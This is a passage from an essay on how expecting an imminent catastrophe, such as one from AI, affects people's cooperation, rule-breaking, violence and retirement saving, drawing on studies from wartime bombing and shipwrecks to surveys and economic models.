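The researchers also looked at players who had quit earlier. A quitter's end was private, because the game world carried on without them, while those who stayed lost it together. Quitters were unusually likely to kill other players on their last day. Among those who stayed, killing ranked only 48th in the list of actions that became more frequent. The shared end may not explain this difference, because the quitters had chosen to leave. Some may have been bored or angry, whereas those who stayed probably liked the game and the people in it.

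Murdering a character on the last day also did little harm, because the company was about to delete it anyway. Players kept their real money and friends, and this was the fourth of five such tests before the launch, so many could expect to meet again in the next one. The drop in self-improvement seems the result most likely to carry over to real life, since Huntington carriers similarly get less schooling.

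### Teenagers who expect to be killed

Some teenagers face a real threat of death. *Might Not Be a Tomorrow* (Brezina, Tekin and Topalli, 2008) used interviews with more than 20,000 American adolescents in 1995 and with most of them again in 1996. The adolescents estimated how likely they were to be killed by the age of 21 and to live to 35. Those who thought they would probably be killed by 21 were 7 percentage points more likely to have pulled a knife or gun on someone in the past year than those who put the chance at about 50%. Those who put the chance lower than that committed fewer offences of every kind.

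Poverty or a violent home could lead a teenager both to commit crimes and to expect an early death. The researchers therefore took account of 59 facts about each person's background, including abuse and whether the father had ever been in jail. They also compared teenagers with their siblings, and with themselves a year earlier. Nearly all the differences stayed in the expected direction, though many became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

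It is harder to establish whether the expectation of an early death or the crime came first, since a boy who robs people at gunpoint has good reason to expect a short life. Brezina and colleagues point out that expectations in 1995 predicted crime in 1996, but this does not settle the matter. A boy who was already robbing people in 1995 probably expected to die young and went on robbing people the next year.

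Later research followed young offenders for longer. *Take My License n' All that Jive, I Can't See... 35* (Piquero, 2016) studied serious young offenders from two American cities over seven years. At about 16, they were asked "How long do you think you'll live?", and their answers ranged from the late teens to over 100. *Youth who fail to envision future commit more crimes according to study* (Hoover, 2014) reports that those who expected to die young went on to commit more crimes, and more serious ones. All of them had already been in serious trouble, so the result is not just a difference between criminals and everyone else. But those who expected the shortest lives may also have kept the most dangerous company.

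Brezina's team also interviewed active street offenders in Atlanta. "Next week might as well be next century," said one 23-year-old, who took this as a reason to get what he could today. Yet when the interviewers asked the offenders to estimate their chance of being killed within five years, nearly all struggled to answer, explaining that they did not think about the future. They seem to have given up planning, rather than estimated a high risk of death and adjusted their plans to it.

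Despair may be part of the reason. In *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors*, Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues (2012) linked the same expectation to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and drug use in young adulthood. These mostly harm the young people themselves, so a calculation that they could get away with robbery would not explain them. Warnings may make matters worse. One of the men in Atlanta, who called himself Cris Cris, said his aunts used to tell him that he would soon be dead, and that this made him want to do "some more bad stuff". His reaction is like that of the villagers in Malawi who took more risks when they thought HIV was almost unavoidable.

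Unlike people who fear AI, these young men lived near the people likely to kill them. Some said they would hurt others because others would do the same to them. Attacking first can make sense for someone who expects to be attacked, however long he would otherwise live. People who fear AI have no such reason to attack their neighbours, so the link between an early death and violence is probably a poor guide to what they will do.

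### When time is short, people choose those they know

The psychologist Laura Carstensen has a much more positive view of how a short future affects people. Her socioemotional selectivity theory began as a way to explain why older people are often happier than younger ones, despite worse health and the deaths of friends. As *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* explains, people have much the same basic goals throughout adulthood but rank them by how much time they think they have left. People who expect to live for decades have reason to meet strangers and learn things that may be useful one day, even if it is dull or unpleasant, while those who expect little time prefer what feels meaningful now, especially being with people they already love.

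In the usual test, people imagine having a free half hour and choose whether to spend it with a close relative or friend, a new acquaintance with whom they seem to have a lot in common, or the author of a book they have read. Older people mostly choose the close relative or friend, while younger people's choices are more evenly spread. If the difference is due to how much time people think they have left rather than their age, young people whose futures seem short should choose as older people do.

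Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson (1998) tested this with gay men, some of whom had HIV, at a time when the virus had usually been fatal. The men grouped descriptions of people they might spend time with. Those with symptoms paid the most attention to how a person would make them feel, much as old people do. Those without the virus grouped the descriptions more like other people their age. The men were of similar ages, so age cannot explain the difference, but illness might, since a sick man needs comfort and has less energy for strangers.

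Healthy people can change their preferences when something other than their own lives is ending. Helene Fung and colleagues (1999) found that as Britain's handover of Hong Kong to China approached, young people there became more likely to choose to spend time with someone close to them. The handover had a known date and affected everyone in the territory, but few expected to die from it. Fung and Carstensen later found a similar shift shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and during Hong Kong's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease.

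Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, repeated the test with four groups of Americans during the pandemic. These are the shares who chose "a member of your immediate family you have not recently seen":

| Date of survey | Aged 18 to 35 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 65% | 72% |
| March 2021, with vaccines available | 58% | 73% |
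| June 2021, with vaccines available | 51% | 71% |

Jiang and Carstensen conclude that the threat of death temporarily gave young people the same preferences as older people. The change among young people fits this conclusion, and the second survey in each year was designed to repeat the first. But older people still chose family more often in 2020, and the April survey included only about a hundred young people, too few to show that the age gap had disappeared.

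A simpler possible explanation is that young people chose relatives because they missed them, since many could not visit their parents in April 2020. By June 2021, more of them had been able to go home. Among unvaccinated people in that last survey, the age groups did not clearly differ, which fits the idea that young people who still felt at risk kept choosing family. But the survey included only 142 unvaccinated people, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

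Other parts of the theory have less support. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which people who saw little time ahead were no happier than others, and sometimes less happy. It is also sometimes unclear what researchers are testing. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed three decades of studies and found they measured "emotionally meaningful goals" in different ways. The most common measure was a preference for positive over negative things, which is quite different from wanting to be near one's family.

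Most of this research concerns endings that people can see coming, whereas people who fear AI face an uncertain one. *Maintaining psychological well-being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* describes interviews with young people at risk who had chosen not to take the genetic test. They felt that their time was limited, much as people who knew they carried the mutation did, which suggests that an uncertain threat may be enough to produce this feeling. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that untested people planned their finances as if they were healthy, but perhaps a person can feel short of time without changing their retirement plans.

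Choosing to spend half an hour with one's sister also doesn't show that a person treats others well. The theory implies that people with little time left will put less effort into acquaintances, so the change that benefits their families could hurt outsiders. For example, a man who goes home to his family may leave his colleagues with his work.

### After wars and disasters

Research on war and disaster covers real behaviour as well as hypothetical choices. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed nearly twenty studies and found that people who had experienced more wartime violence usually cooperated more within their communities afterwards. In Sierra Leone, for example, John Bellows and Edward Miguel (2009) found that people whose families had suffered more in the civil war were more likely to vote and attend community meetings.

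Voors and colleagues, who found people less patient after the civil war in Burundi, also measured generosity. People more exposed to the war gave more to their neighbours. If they had been kind only because they expected kindness in return, impatience should have made them less generous. Something else must have outweighed their impatience, such as sympathy or a stronger attachment to people who had been through the same war.

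This generosity often has limits. Bauer and colleagues (2014) studied people in Georgia and Sierra Leone who had been children or teenagers during a war. Those most affected by the war shared more equally with their own group, but not with outsiders. In Tajikistan, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues (2013) found that people who had suffered in the civil war trusted others in their own community less. Neighbours there had often been on opposite sides, so an outside enemy had not united them.

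Disasters without an enemy can bring people together too. In a later study, Cassar and colleagues (2017) found that people in Thai villages hit by the 2004 tsunami were more trusting several years afterwards. Responses to September 11 were more mixed. Grant and Wade-Benzoni (2009) describe some employees who were too anxious to go to work and others who made remarkable efforts to help people. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005) reported that many Americans said they were giving more to charity and going to church more, while others said they were overeating and overspending. Those are anecdotes, and the same person may have done several of these things.

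Nearly all this evidence comes from survivors, who could expect to live for years next to the people they helped. Shipwrecks are among the few cases where researchers can study how people behaved when they expected to die together within hours or minutes. Bruno Frey and colleagues (2010) compared the *Titanic*, which took more than two and a half hours to sink, with the *Lusitania*, which sank in eighteen minutes. Women and children were more likely than others to survive the *Titanic*, while on the *Lusitania* people between 16 and 35 had the advantage, presumably because they could run and push. The economists suggest that people need time for good manners to override their instinct to save themselves.

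The *Titanic*, where women survived more often than men, was unusual. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people and found that women generally survived less often than men, and passengers less often than crew. Men's greater strength and the crew's knowledge of the way to the deck must explain some of this, so the findings do not prove that men and crew pushed others aside. But they give no support to the idea that people facing death together usually put the weakest first.

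### When people cheat and when they draw closer

The economists and the psychologists agree that people who expect a short future have less reason to make an effort with a new acquaintance who can repay it only years from now. They disagree about family and friends. A purely selfish person would cheat an old friend at their last meeting as readily as anyone else. But an evening with an old friend is enjoyable at the time, and a high risk of catastrophe does not change that. People who find kindness rewarding in itself should therefore stay kind even when they expect a short future.

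The source of the danger probably matters as much as how imminent it is. The villagers in Thailand faced a threat from outside and needed each other's help. The young men in Atlanta feared people who lived close by, and in Tajikistan former enemies lived side by side. When other people are the threat, someone who expects to die soon may see little point in restraint. People with no quarrel can also become rivals when there are too few means of escape, as on a sinking ship.

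For most people who fear AI, the danger does not come from neighbours or colleagues and has no fixed date, and they will probably still be dealing with the same people next year. They have good reason to remain honest with those people, and may well become closer to their families. If their behaviour gets worse, they will probably first neglect things that bring benefits slowly, such as training a successor or maintaining a professional reputation that will matter only in twenty years. Employees of rival AI companies are a harder case because each side may see the other as part of the danger.

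Someone might also break a promise because she believes it would help prevent the catastrophe. That is emergency reasoning rather than an end effect, and she might do it even if she expected to spend the next forty years among the people she had deceived.

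## When high stakes are used to justify breaking rules

Emergency reasoning is the argument that very high stakes permit acts that are normally forbidden. Suppose an engineer has promised to keep her company's secrets, but comes to believe that leaking them would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and almost nobody would put a promise ahead of 8,000 lives.

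The argument is strong because it rests on few assumptions. The engineer can accept it without believing that only consequences matter. Most people who take promises seriously would still break one to save a drowning child, so they accept that duties can give way. If extinction is worse than anything that has ever overridden a duty, the only remaining question is how much the act would help. Counting future generations greatly increases the number of lives at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) used a conservative figure of 10^16 future lives. At that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom was arguing about what humanity should prioritize, not about when to break rules, but someone looking for a reason to break a rule could use the same calculation.

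### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer made the best-known attempt to limit such reasoning. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians, which the rules of war otherwise forbid, only in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of a kind far worse than ordinary defeat, such as conquest by the Nazis, and the state must have no other way to defend itself.

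Walzer thought Britain may have met these conditions when it began bombing German cities, because it stood almost alone and had few other means of attack. By the middle of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, and the justification no longer applied. The bombing continued for three more years, during which it killed most of its victims.

Even the early bombing is a doubtful case, because a desperate situation makes people want a measure to work but is no evidence that it will. In August 1941, a British government study of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The bombers did least to win the war in the period when Walzer's argument most supports using them.

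Extinction is clearly an exceptional kind of danger, but it is harder to say whether it is close. The researcher with a hazard rate of 6.9% thinks the world has a 93% chance of getting through the coming year, so on Walzer's test she should probably try ordinary means first. She could reply that with AI, the last chance to act may come years before the danger is visible. That is a fair objection to requiring that the danger be close, but dropping the requirement removes the limit that other people can check most easily.

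Walzer also gave this permission to political communities and their leaders, not to private individuals. He thought that even a leader who is right to use it has done wrong and should carry the guilt. That can seem paradoxical, but it gives a leader who expects to answer for an act a reason to be sure that it is necessary.

### What can go wrong with the engineer's sum

The engineer may be wrong about whether her leak would lower the risk of extinction. It might warn the public, or it might help a more reckless company copy the model. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. With eight billion lives at stake, the leak saves 1,600 lives on average. If the true odds are the other way round, it causes 1,600 deaths on average. Higher stakes increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, so they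 don't help her with the hardest question, which is whether the leak would raise or lower the risk.

High stakes are an even worse justification for breaking rules when the probabilities are very small. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a one in ten billion chance of saving them counts as much as a million deaths in an expected-value calculation. Nobody can estimate such chances, and a person can make up one story in which almost any act saves the world and another in which the same act dooms it.

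Her errors are also unlikely to be random. Someone angry with her employer will find it easier to believe that a leak would help, just as an executive who loves building AI will find it easier to believe that a careful company must keep competing. One rough check is to ask whether she has ever concluded that the emergency required her to do something she would hate, such as giving up her career or helping a rival get the credit.

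Suppose that twenty people know a secret, that leaking it would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 64%. With a hundred people it is over 99%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the act decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to be mistaken. They suggest that each person should take into account that others with the same information have held back.

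Colleagues read the same reports and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent and the real chance is lower than 64%. Deferring to the group is also risky, because its members can all be wrong and may all have a financial reason to keep quiet. The curse is a good argument for consulting people before acting, particularly people outside the company who gain nothing either way, but not for never reporting wrongdoing.

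The last objection is that people lose trust in someone who reasons this way. The Cornell Daily Sun (2016) describes a study by researchers at Cornell and Oxford in which people consistently trusted someone less if that person said they would sacrifice one person to save many. They were less mistrustful if the person had found the decision very difficult. If the engineer is known to break promises whenever she thinks the stakes are high enough, nobody who doubts her estimates of the stakes can rely on her word. This matters a great deal for AI because rival companies and governments that want to slow down together would have to believe each other's promises.

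None of these objections shows that rules never give way. Someone who would let everyone die to avoid telling one lie has not understood what the rule against lying is for. Some philosophers therefore hold that a duty binds only up to a threshold of harm. Critics reply that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is hard to explain why a thousand lives would justify an act but 999 would not. This fault seems tolerable because most legal limits share it. But the cases where a rule obviously gives way are those where the danger is plain to everyone and the act will clearly stop it, and neither is true of the engineer's case. She could still resign, object openly or go to a regulator, and each would do less damage than breaking the rule if she turned out to be wrong.

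### How people judge rules when the stakes are high

Many people with no training in philosophy seem to reason rather as Walzer does. Most think it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of it to save the five. One explanation is that pushing someone feels horrible. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, tested this by removing most of the horror, using teacups instead of people. A mother has forbidden her children to break any teacups. In one case, a child diverts a toy train so that it crushes one cup instead of several. In a separate case, another child throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from crushing several others. People still judged the two acts differently, which suggests that they were applying a rule and not only reacting to horror.

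In a third experiment, people judged separately whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong all things considered, and they distinguished between the two. This distinction matters most in a catastrophic case, such as killing one person to stop a man-made virus from killing a vast number. Someone can say that the killing breaks a rule that still counts without concluding that it would be wrong overall. Bartels (2008) built on this work and concluded that emotional reactions, the number of lives at stake and individual differences all affect people's judgments.

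In these dilemmas, the experimenter tells people that the sacrifice will work, which removes the uncertainty that makes the engineer's decision hard. People may also act differently from how they say they would. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* (2018) covers research in which Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave students what seemed to be a real choice between letting five mice get an electric shock and redirecting it to one. The students' answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did. In later experiments with painful but safe shocks to human volunteers, Bostyn's team found that such answers did predict behaviour somewhat.

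### Seminarians in a hurry

People who think time is short may also neglect a duty without deciding to. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. On the way, each student passed a man working for the psychologists, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. An assistant had told some students they were already late, some that the other building was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

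| What the assistant implied | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Go straight over | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Already late | 1 of 10 (10%) |

About half of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest walks past an injured man and a despised foreigner stops to help. Some of them stepped over the man in the doorway. Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable had not made the students more likely to help.

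That conclusion does not follow from their numbers. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a blog post about the statistics, points out that 10 of the 19 students who were to speak about the parable helped, compared with 6 of the 21 who were to speak about careers. The parable may have nearly doubled the rate of helping, but the study was too small to show whether it did. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald made a similar objection in 1975.

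The same weakness affects the more famous result about hurry, although fewer people mention it. The groups were uneven because of a mistake in the random assignment, and the comparison rests on ten hurried students. If one more of them had stopped, the difference between them and everyone else would no longer be statistically significant on a standard exact test. It is believable that hurry makes people less likely to help, and *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several other studies in which people short of time helped less. But the drop from 63% to 10% is not a reliable measure of how much hurry matters.

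The students' accounts afterwards may be more useful than the percentages. Some did not realise that the man might need help until they had passed him. Others noticed, and arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because an assistant was waiting for them, so Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". An engineer rushing to finish a safety test before a launch could be in a similar position if people were depending on her to be quick and she never consciously chose to ignore anything else.

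However, being late for an appointment is very different from expecting a catastrophe within ten years, and the effects of time pressure vary even in the laboratory. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, a study of young children, notes that adults under time pressure became more cooperative in some experiments and more selfish in others. According to *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, hurried people have tended to judge moral dilemmas by rules, because working out the consequences takes time. If so, people mostly use an emergency to justify breaking rules when they have had plenty of time to think.

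### The German bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had years to think. Many had fled Europe and feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944, had worried about the morality of such a weapon since 1939. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his.

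In 1942, Germany gave up any serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. The Allies still had reason to fear one, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Allied intelligence was poor. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Rotblat heard around then that the German project had ended, asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave it for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

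In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat explained why he thought the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work and would discuss its use later. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide. He was writing from memory forty years later and had a motive to contrast the others with himself. But Richard Feynman, who stayed, described his own case in much the same way. He said he had joined because of the Germans and never thought to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

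Some who stayed did object. Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss what the bomb would mean for the world. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project by warning President Roosevelt about Germany, gathered about seventy signatures in Chicago on a petition against using the bomb before Japan had been offered clear terms of surrender. The petition had no effect. Whatever one thinks of Hiroshima, ending the war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue, so it would be unfair to call every new justification an excuse.

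Still, the Manhattan Project supports one worry better than any experiment does, which is that exceptions made for an emergency can outlast it. The scientists set aside their usual scruples because they feared a German bomb, but the work went on after that fear had gone. By then they had colleagues, momentum and a fascinating problem that was close to a solution. Rotblat's example suggests writing down at the start what news would make one stop. It also shows that acting on conscience may require breaking very few rules. He betrayed no secrets and sabotaged nothing, so he would have done little harm if he had been wrong about Germany.

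The comparison with AI is imperfect because the physicists feared what an enemy would do with the bomb, while many people who work on AI also fear the technology they are building.

### Why most apocalyptic groups stay peaceful

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had taught that a world war was coming and that only his followers could survive it or save others. He also used religion to justify killing as an emergency measure, teaching that it could rescue a person's soul from worse sins.

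The order of events suggests that the prophecy alone did not make the group violent. Ian Reader's *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000) describes how a follower died during harsh training in 1988 and the leaders hid the death. The next year they killed a member who knew about it and wanted to leave, and then a lawyer working against them, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara's teaching grew more violent as the group had more crimes to justify and conceal. The immediate purpose of the subway attack was probably to disrupt a police raid the leaders knew was coming.

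The Millerites, Dorothy Martin's circle and Harold Camping's followers were as sure of the end as Aum's members, or nearly so, but they attacked nobody. They expected God or the aliens to do everything, so violence could not have helped. They also mostly lived among neighbours and relatives who disagreed with them, and they could leave. Aum's most committed members had cut off their families, given the group their property and lived under a leader who punished doubt. The group also had the money and the chemists to make sarin. Outside pressure can also matter. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, distinguishes groups that start violence from those that outsiders attack, such as the Branch Davidians, whose confrontation with American federal agents at Waco in 1993 ended in dozens of deaths.

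Scholars have drawn these distinctions from a few notorious cases, and nobody has counted the isolated groups with domineering leaders that never hurt anyone. Nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, but very few of them ever attack anyone because of it, so the belief is almost useless for predicting who will be violent.

### Violence and the fear of AI

Very little has been proved about violence by people who fear AI. The most serious case is an April 2026 attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man of throwing a petrol bomb over the fence and threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. They say he had written against AI companies and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses.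 He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time. When the report appeared on 8 July, the court had not held a preliminary hearing. Even if prosecutors prove what he did, it may remain unclear how much of it was due to a belief about AI.

Groups that campaign against advanced AI because they think it could kill everyone have rejected violence. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, tells its volunteers to keep protests peaceful and lawful. Stop AI goes further and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but its members do this openly and accept arrest. In November 2025 it announced that it had warned the police and AI companies about a member who it feared might become violent. Blocking a door is a mild way of breaking rules in response to a perceived emergency, and it avoids several of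 the objections to the engineer's leak. Everyone can see the act and dispute it, and the damage lasts less than a day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, draws the line roughly where Walzer does. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he argued that governments should agree to stop training the most powerful systems and be willing to enforce the ban with an air strike on a rogue data centre. He has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals, partly because it would not work. An attack on one executive or building would leave every other company free to continue, and would make it harder to persuade governments to agree to a ban.

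## Money, work and family among people who expect transformative AI soon

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has responded to the same fear in a much more ordinary way, by not saving for retirement. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports on Soares's interview that October with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, on Thompson's podcast. Soares still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened at Google, but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left, which implies a hazard rate of at least 6.9% a year.

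There is little evidence about people who, like Soares, expect transformative AI soon. Most of it comes from interviews with well-known people and from forum members who chose to describe their finances. Nobody seems to have compared the savings of a representative sample of this group with everyone else's.

Soares's payments into his Google 401(k) would have stopped whatever he believed about AI, because he left the company in 2014 and workers cannot keep paying into a former employer's plan. But he could have opened another account, and he says he does not save for retirement.

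Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that by the time he could draw on retirement savings, he expected everything to be automated, if people were still around. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel on a podcast that year that he had cancelled his 401(k) contributions. He found it hard to imagine money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would look so different, and he disliked the limited choice of investments. He said he might start contributing again.

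People who ignore pensions can still save. Patel had never looked into opening a retirement account, but when his podcast earned some advertising money, he put it straight into Nvidia shares. Researchers at leading AI companies often own shares in their employers, which makes a pension less important to them than to most people.

### Forum members and a bunker

Less prominent people gave mixed answers in online threads about short AI timelines. One had opted out of workplace pensions, and another still saved for retirement but spent more freely. A third had once aimed to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30% to 50%, which is still far more than most people save.

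In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect transformative AI soon. The first two members to reply both argued against stopping, and one of them had become more careful with money. That member pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. Some AIDS patients were in a similar position when they outlived their plans.

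Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, according to Fortune (2025). He expected governments to want the technology so much that the scientists would need protection, and said that going into the bunker would be optional. A bunker might help people survive a conflict over AI, but it would be little use against an AI that set out to kill everyone.

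### The nearest thing to a representative survey

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads. In December 2024 and December 2025, workers reported whether they expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. Those who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they did, after adjustment for income, age and other differences.

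Precautionary saving should have led worried workers to save more. The economists suggest that these workers may already have been short of money. In 2025, 35% of workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of the rest. Accounting for this made the estimated link between AI fears and lower saving slightly weaker and less precise. The economists also define saving as income that a worker neither spends nor invests, so someone who moved money from a bank account into shares might count as saving less.

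The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that fears of losing a job to AI affected how much people expected to save. The evidence is a correlation, so it cannot establish that the fears had this effect, and workers who fear losing their jobs still expect to grow old. The young Americans surveyed by the pension company TIAA also expect to grow old. Fore (2026), in *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most*, reports that 51% of them fear AI will reduce their retirement savings. People who thought AI would kill them before they retired would have little reason to worry about that.

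### Too rich to need a pension

Elon Musk thinks people can stop saving for retirement because he expects AI to bring abundance rather than catastrophe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI is going*, quotes his advice from a January 2026 podcast: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." Musk predicts that AI will surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and that AI and robots will eventually let everyone have whatever they want. If so, a person's standard of living would no longer depend on wages or savings.

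The economist Allison Schrager replied in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that AI may turn out like railways or electricity, which transformed life while American growth averaged just under 2% a year. Shares would then do well, but not well enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI does much more, such as curing cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. They will still want human carers, whose wages will probably rise. If AI disappoints, share prices may fall for years, and the government will have less tax revenue to pay for pensions.

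Schrager accepts that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but says this should not decide anyone's retirement plans. That is good advice for someone who puts the risk at 1%, but Soares puts it above 50%. In her reply to Musk, she also partly denies his premise, because if robots supplied everything at almost no cost, a longer retirement would cost almost nothing too. Her stronger point is that nobody, including Musk, knows which future is coming. Musk can also afford to be wrong about this, unlike almost anyone who might take his advice.

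### Saving to own part of the AI economy

AI could make a country rich without benefiting everyone in it. In Maresca's 2025 model, households save to win control of AI labour, and each household's share is proportional to its wealth when the AI arrives, raised to the power *λ* (lambda). A household with twice its neighbour's wealth gets twice as much AI labour if *λ* is 1, and four times as much if *λ* is 2. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount.

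With *λ* at 1, households initially save about 80% of economic output. With *λ* at 0, they expect to become richer anyway, so they run down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca admits that the 80% is extreme and expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to lead to much less saving in practice.

In Maresca's model, the extra saving doesn't increase any household's share of AI labour, because all households start with the same wealth and beliefs and so save the same extra amount. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. In reality, most people are not racing to prepare for transformative AI, so someone who saved more might gain a larger share. The model also assumes a fixed amount of AI labour, whereas real savings could pay for data centres and so create more of it.

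An ordinary saver may have little to gain from this race if *λ* is high. A household with a tenth of its neighbour's wealth would get a tenth as much AI labour if *λ* is 1, but only a ten-thousandth if *λ* is 4. Buying bonds would not improve a household's position, because only ownership of capital counts in the model. The risk of extinction, which Maresca leaves out, would also weaken the motive to save.

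*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines whether savers should buy shares in AI companies. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, had AI agents write most of the paper, and warns in the preface that one of its results, about when people would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. In the model's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total spending by half but halves the typical household's share, so that household has 25% less to spend. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those from other companies rise to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore act as insurance, because they do best when the household is worse off.

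AI shares are expensive as insurance against such a leap. If a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, investors in the model pay about 26 times a year's dividends for AI shares and 13 times for other shares. If a fifth of leaps kill everyone, the figures fall to about 20 and 12, because investors who die can't use the payout. AI shares are also incomplete insurance, since the public can't buy the stakes that founders keep or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

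If AI disappoints, as in Schrager's gloomier case, AI shares could do worse than others and the household would have paid for insurance it did not need. How much that matters depends on the person's job. A translator who fears that AI will replace her has a good reason to own some AI shares, but a data centre engineer has less reason because he could lose both his job and his savings in an AI slump.

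### Four futures for a saved dollar

Suppose a woman in her thirties thinks that by the time she retires, AI may have killed everyone, made everyone rich, or taken her job and left her with little support. She also thinks she may have an ordinary retirement. Assume that each dollar she has saved will be worth twice as much to her if AI takes her job as in an ordinary retirement, because she will have less to live on.

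| Outcome | Chance | Value of a saved dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Abundance | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Displacement | 20% | $2 | $0.40 |
| Ordinary retirement | 40% | $1 | $0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | $0.80 |

She thinks a transformation is more likely than not, but a dollar she saves still has 80% of its normal expected value. In the two-period model of saving, she should save 89% of her normal amount if *θ* is 1 and 96% if *θ* is 3.

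David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, proposes a simpler rule in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*. Under this rule, people would estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The woman in the example puts this chance at 40%, so she would save 40% of her normal amount.

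The rule is easy to remember, but most people who follow it will probably save too little. In the two-period model, she would still save 57% of her normal amount if *θ* is 1 and 85% if it is 3, even if savings were worthless to her after any transformation, because running out of money in an ordinary retirement would be so bad. Denkenberger notes that his own early calculations also supported saving somewhat more than the rule implies. He makes exceptions for people whose employers contribute generously and for those who expect AI to take their jobs soon, though he thinks the second group would gain even more from being ready to change careers. The exception for that group could matter more than the rule if many people have reason to fear for their jobs.

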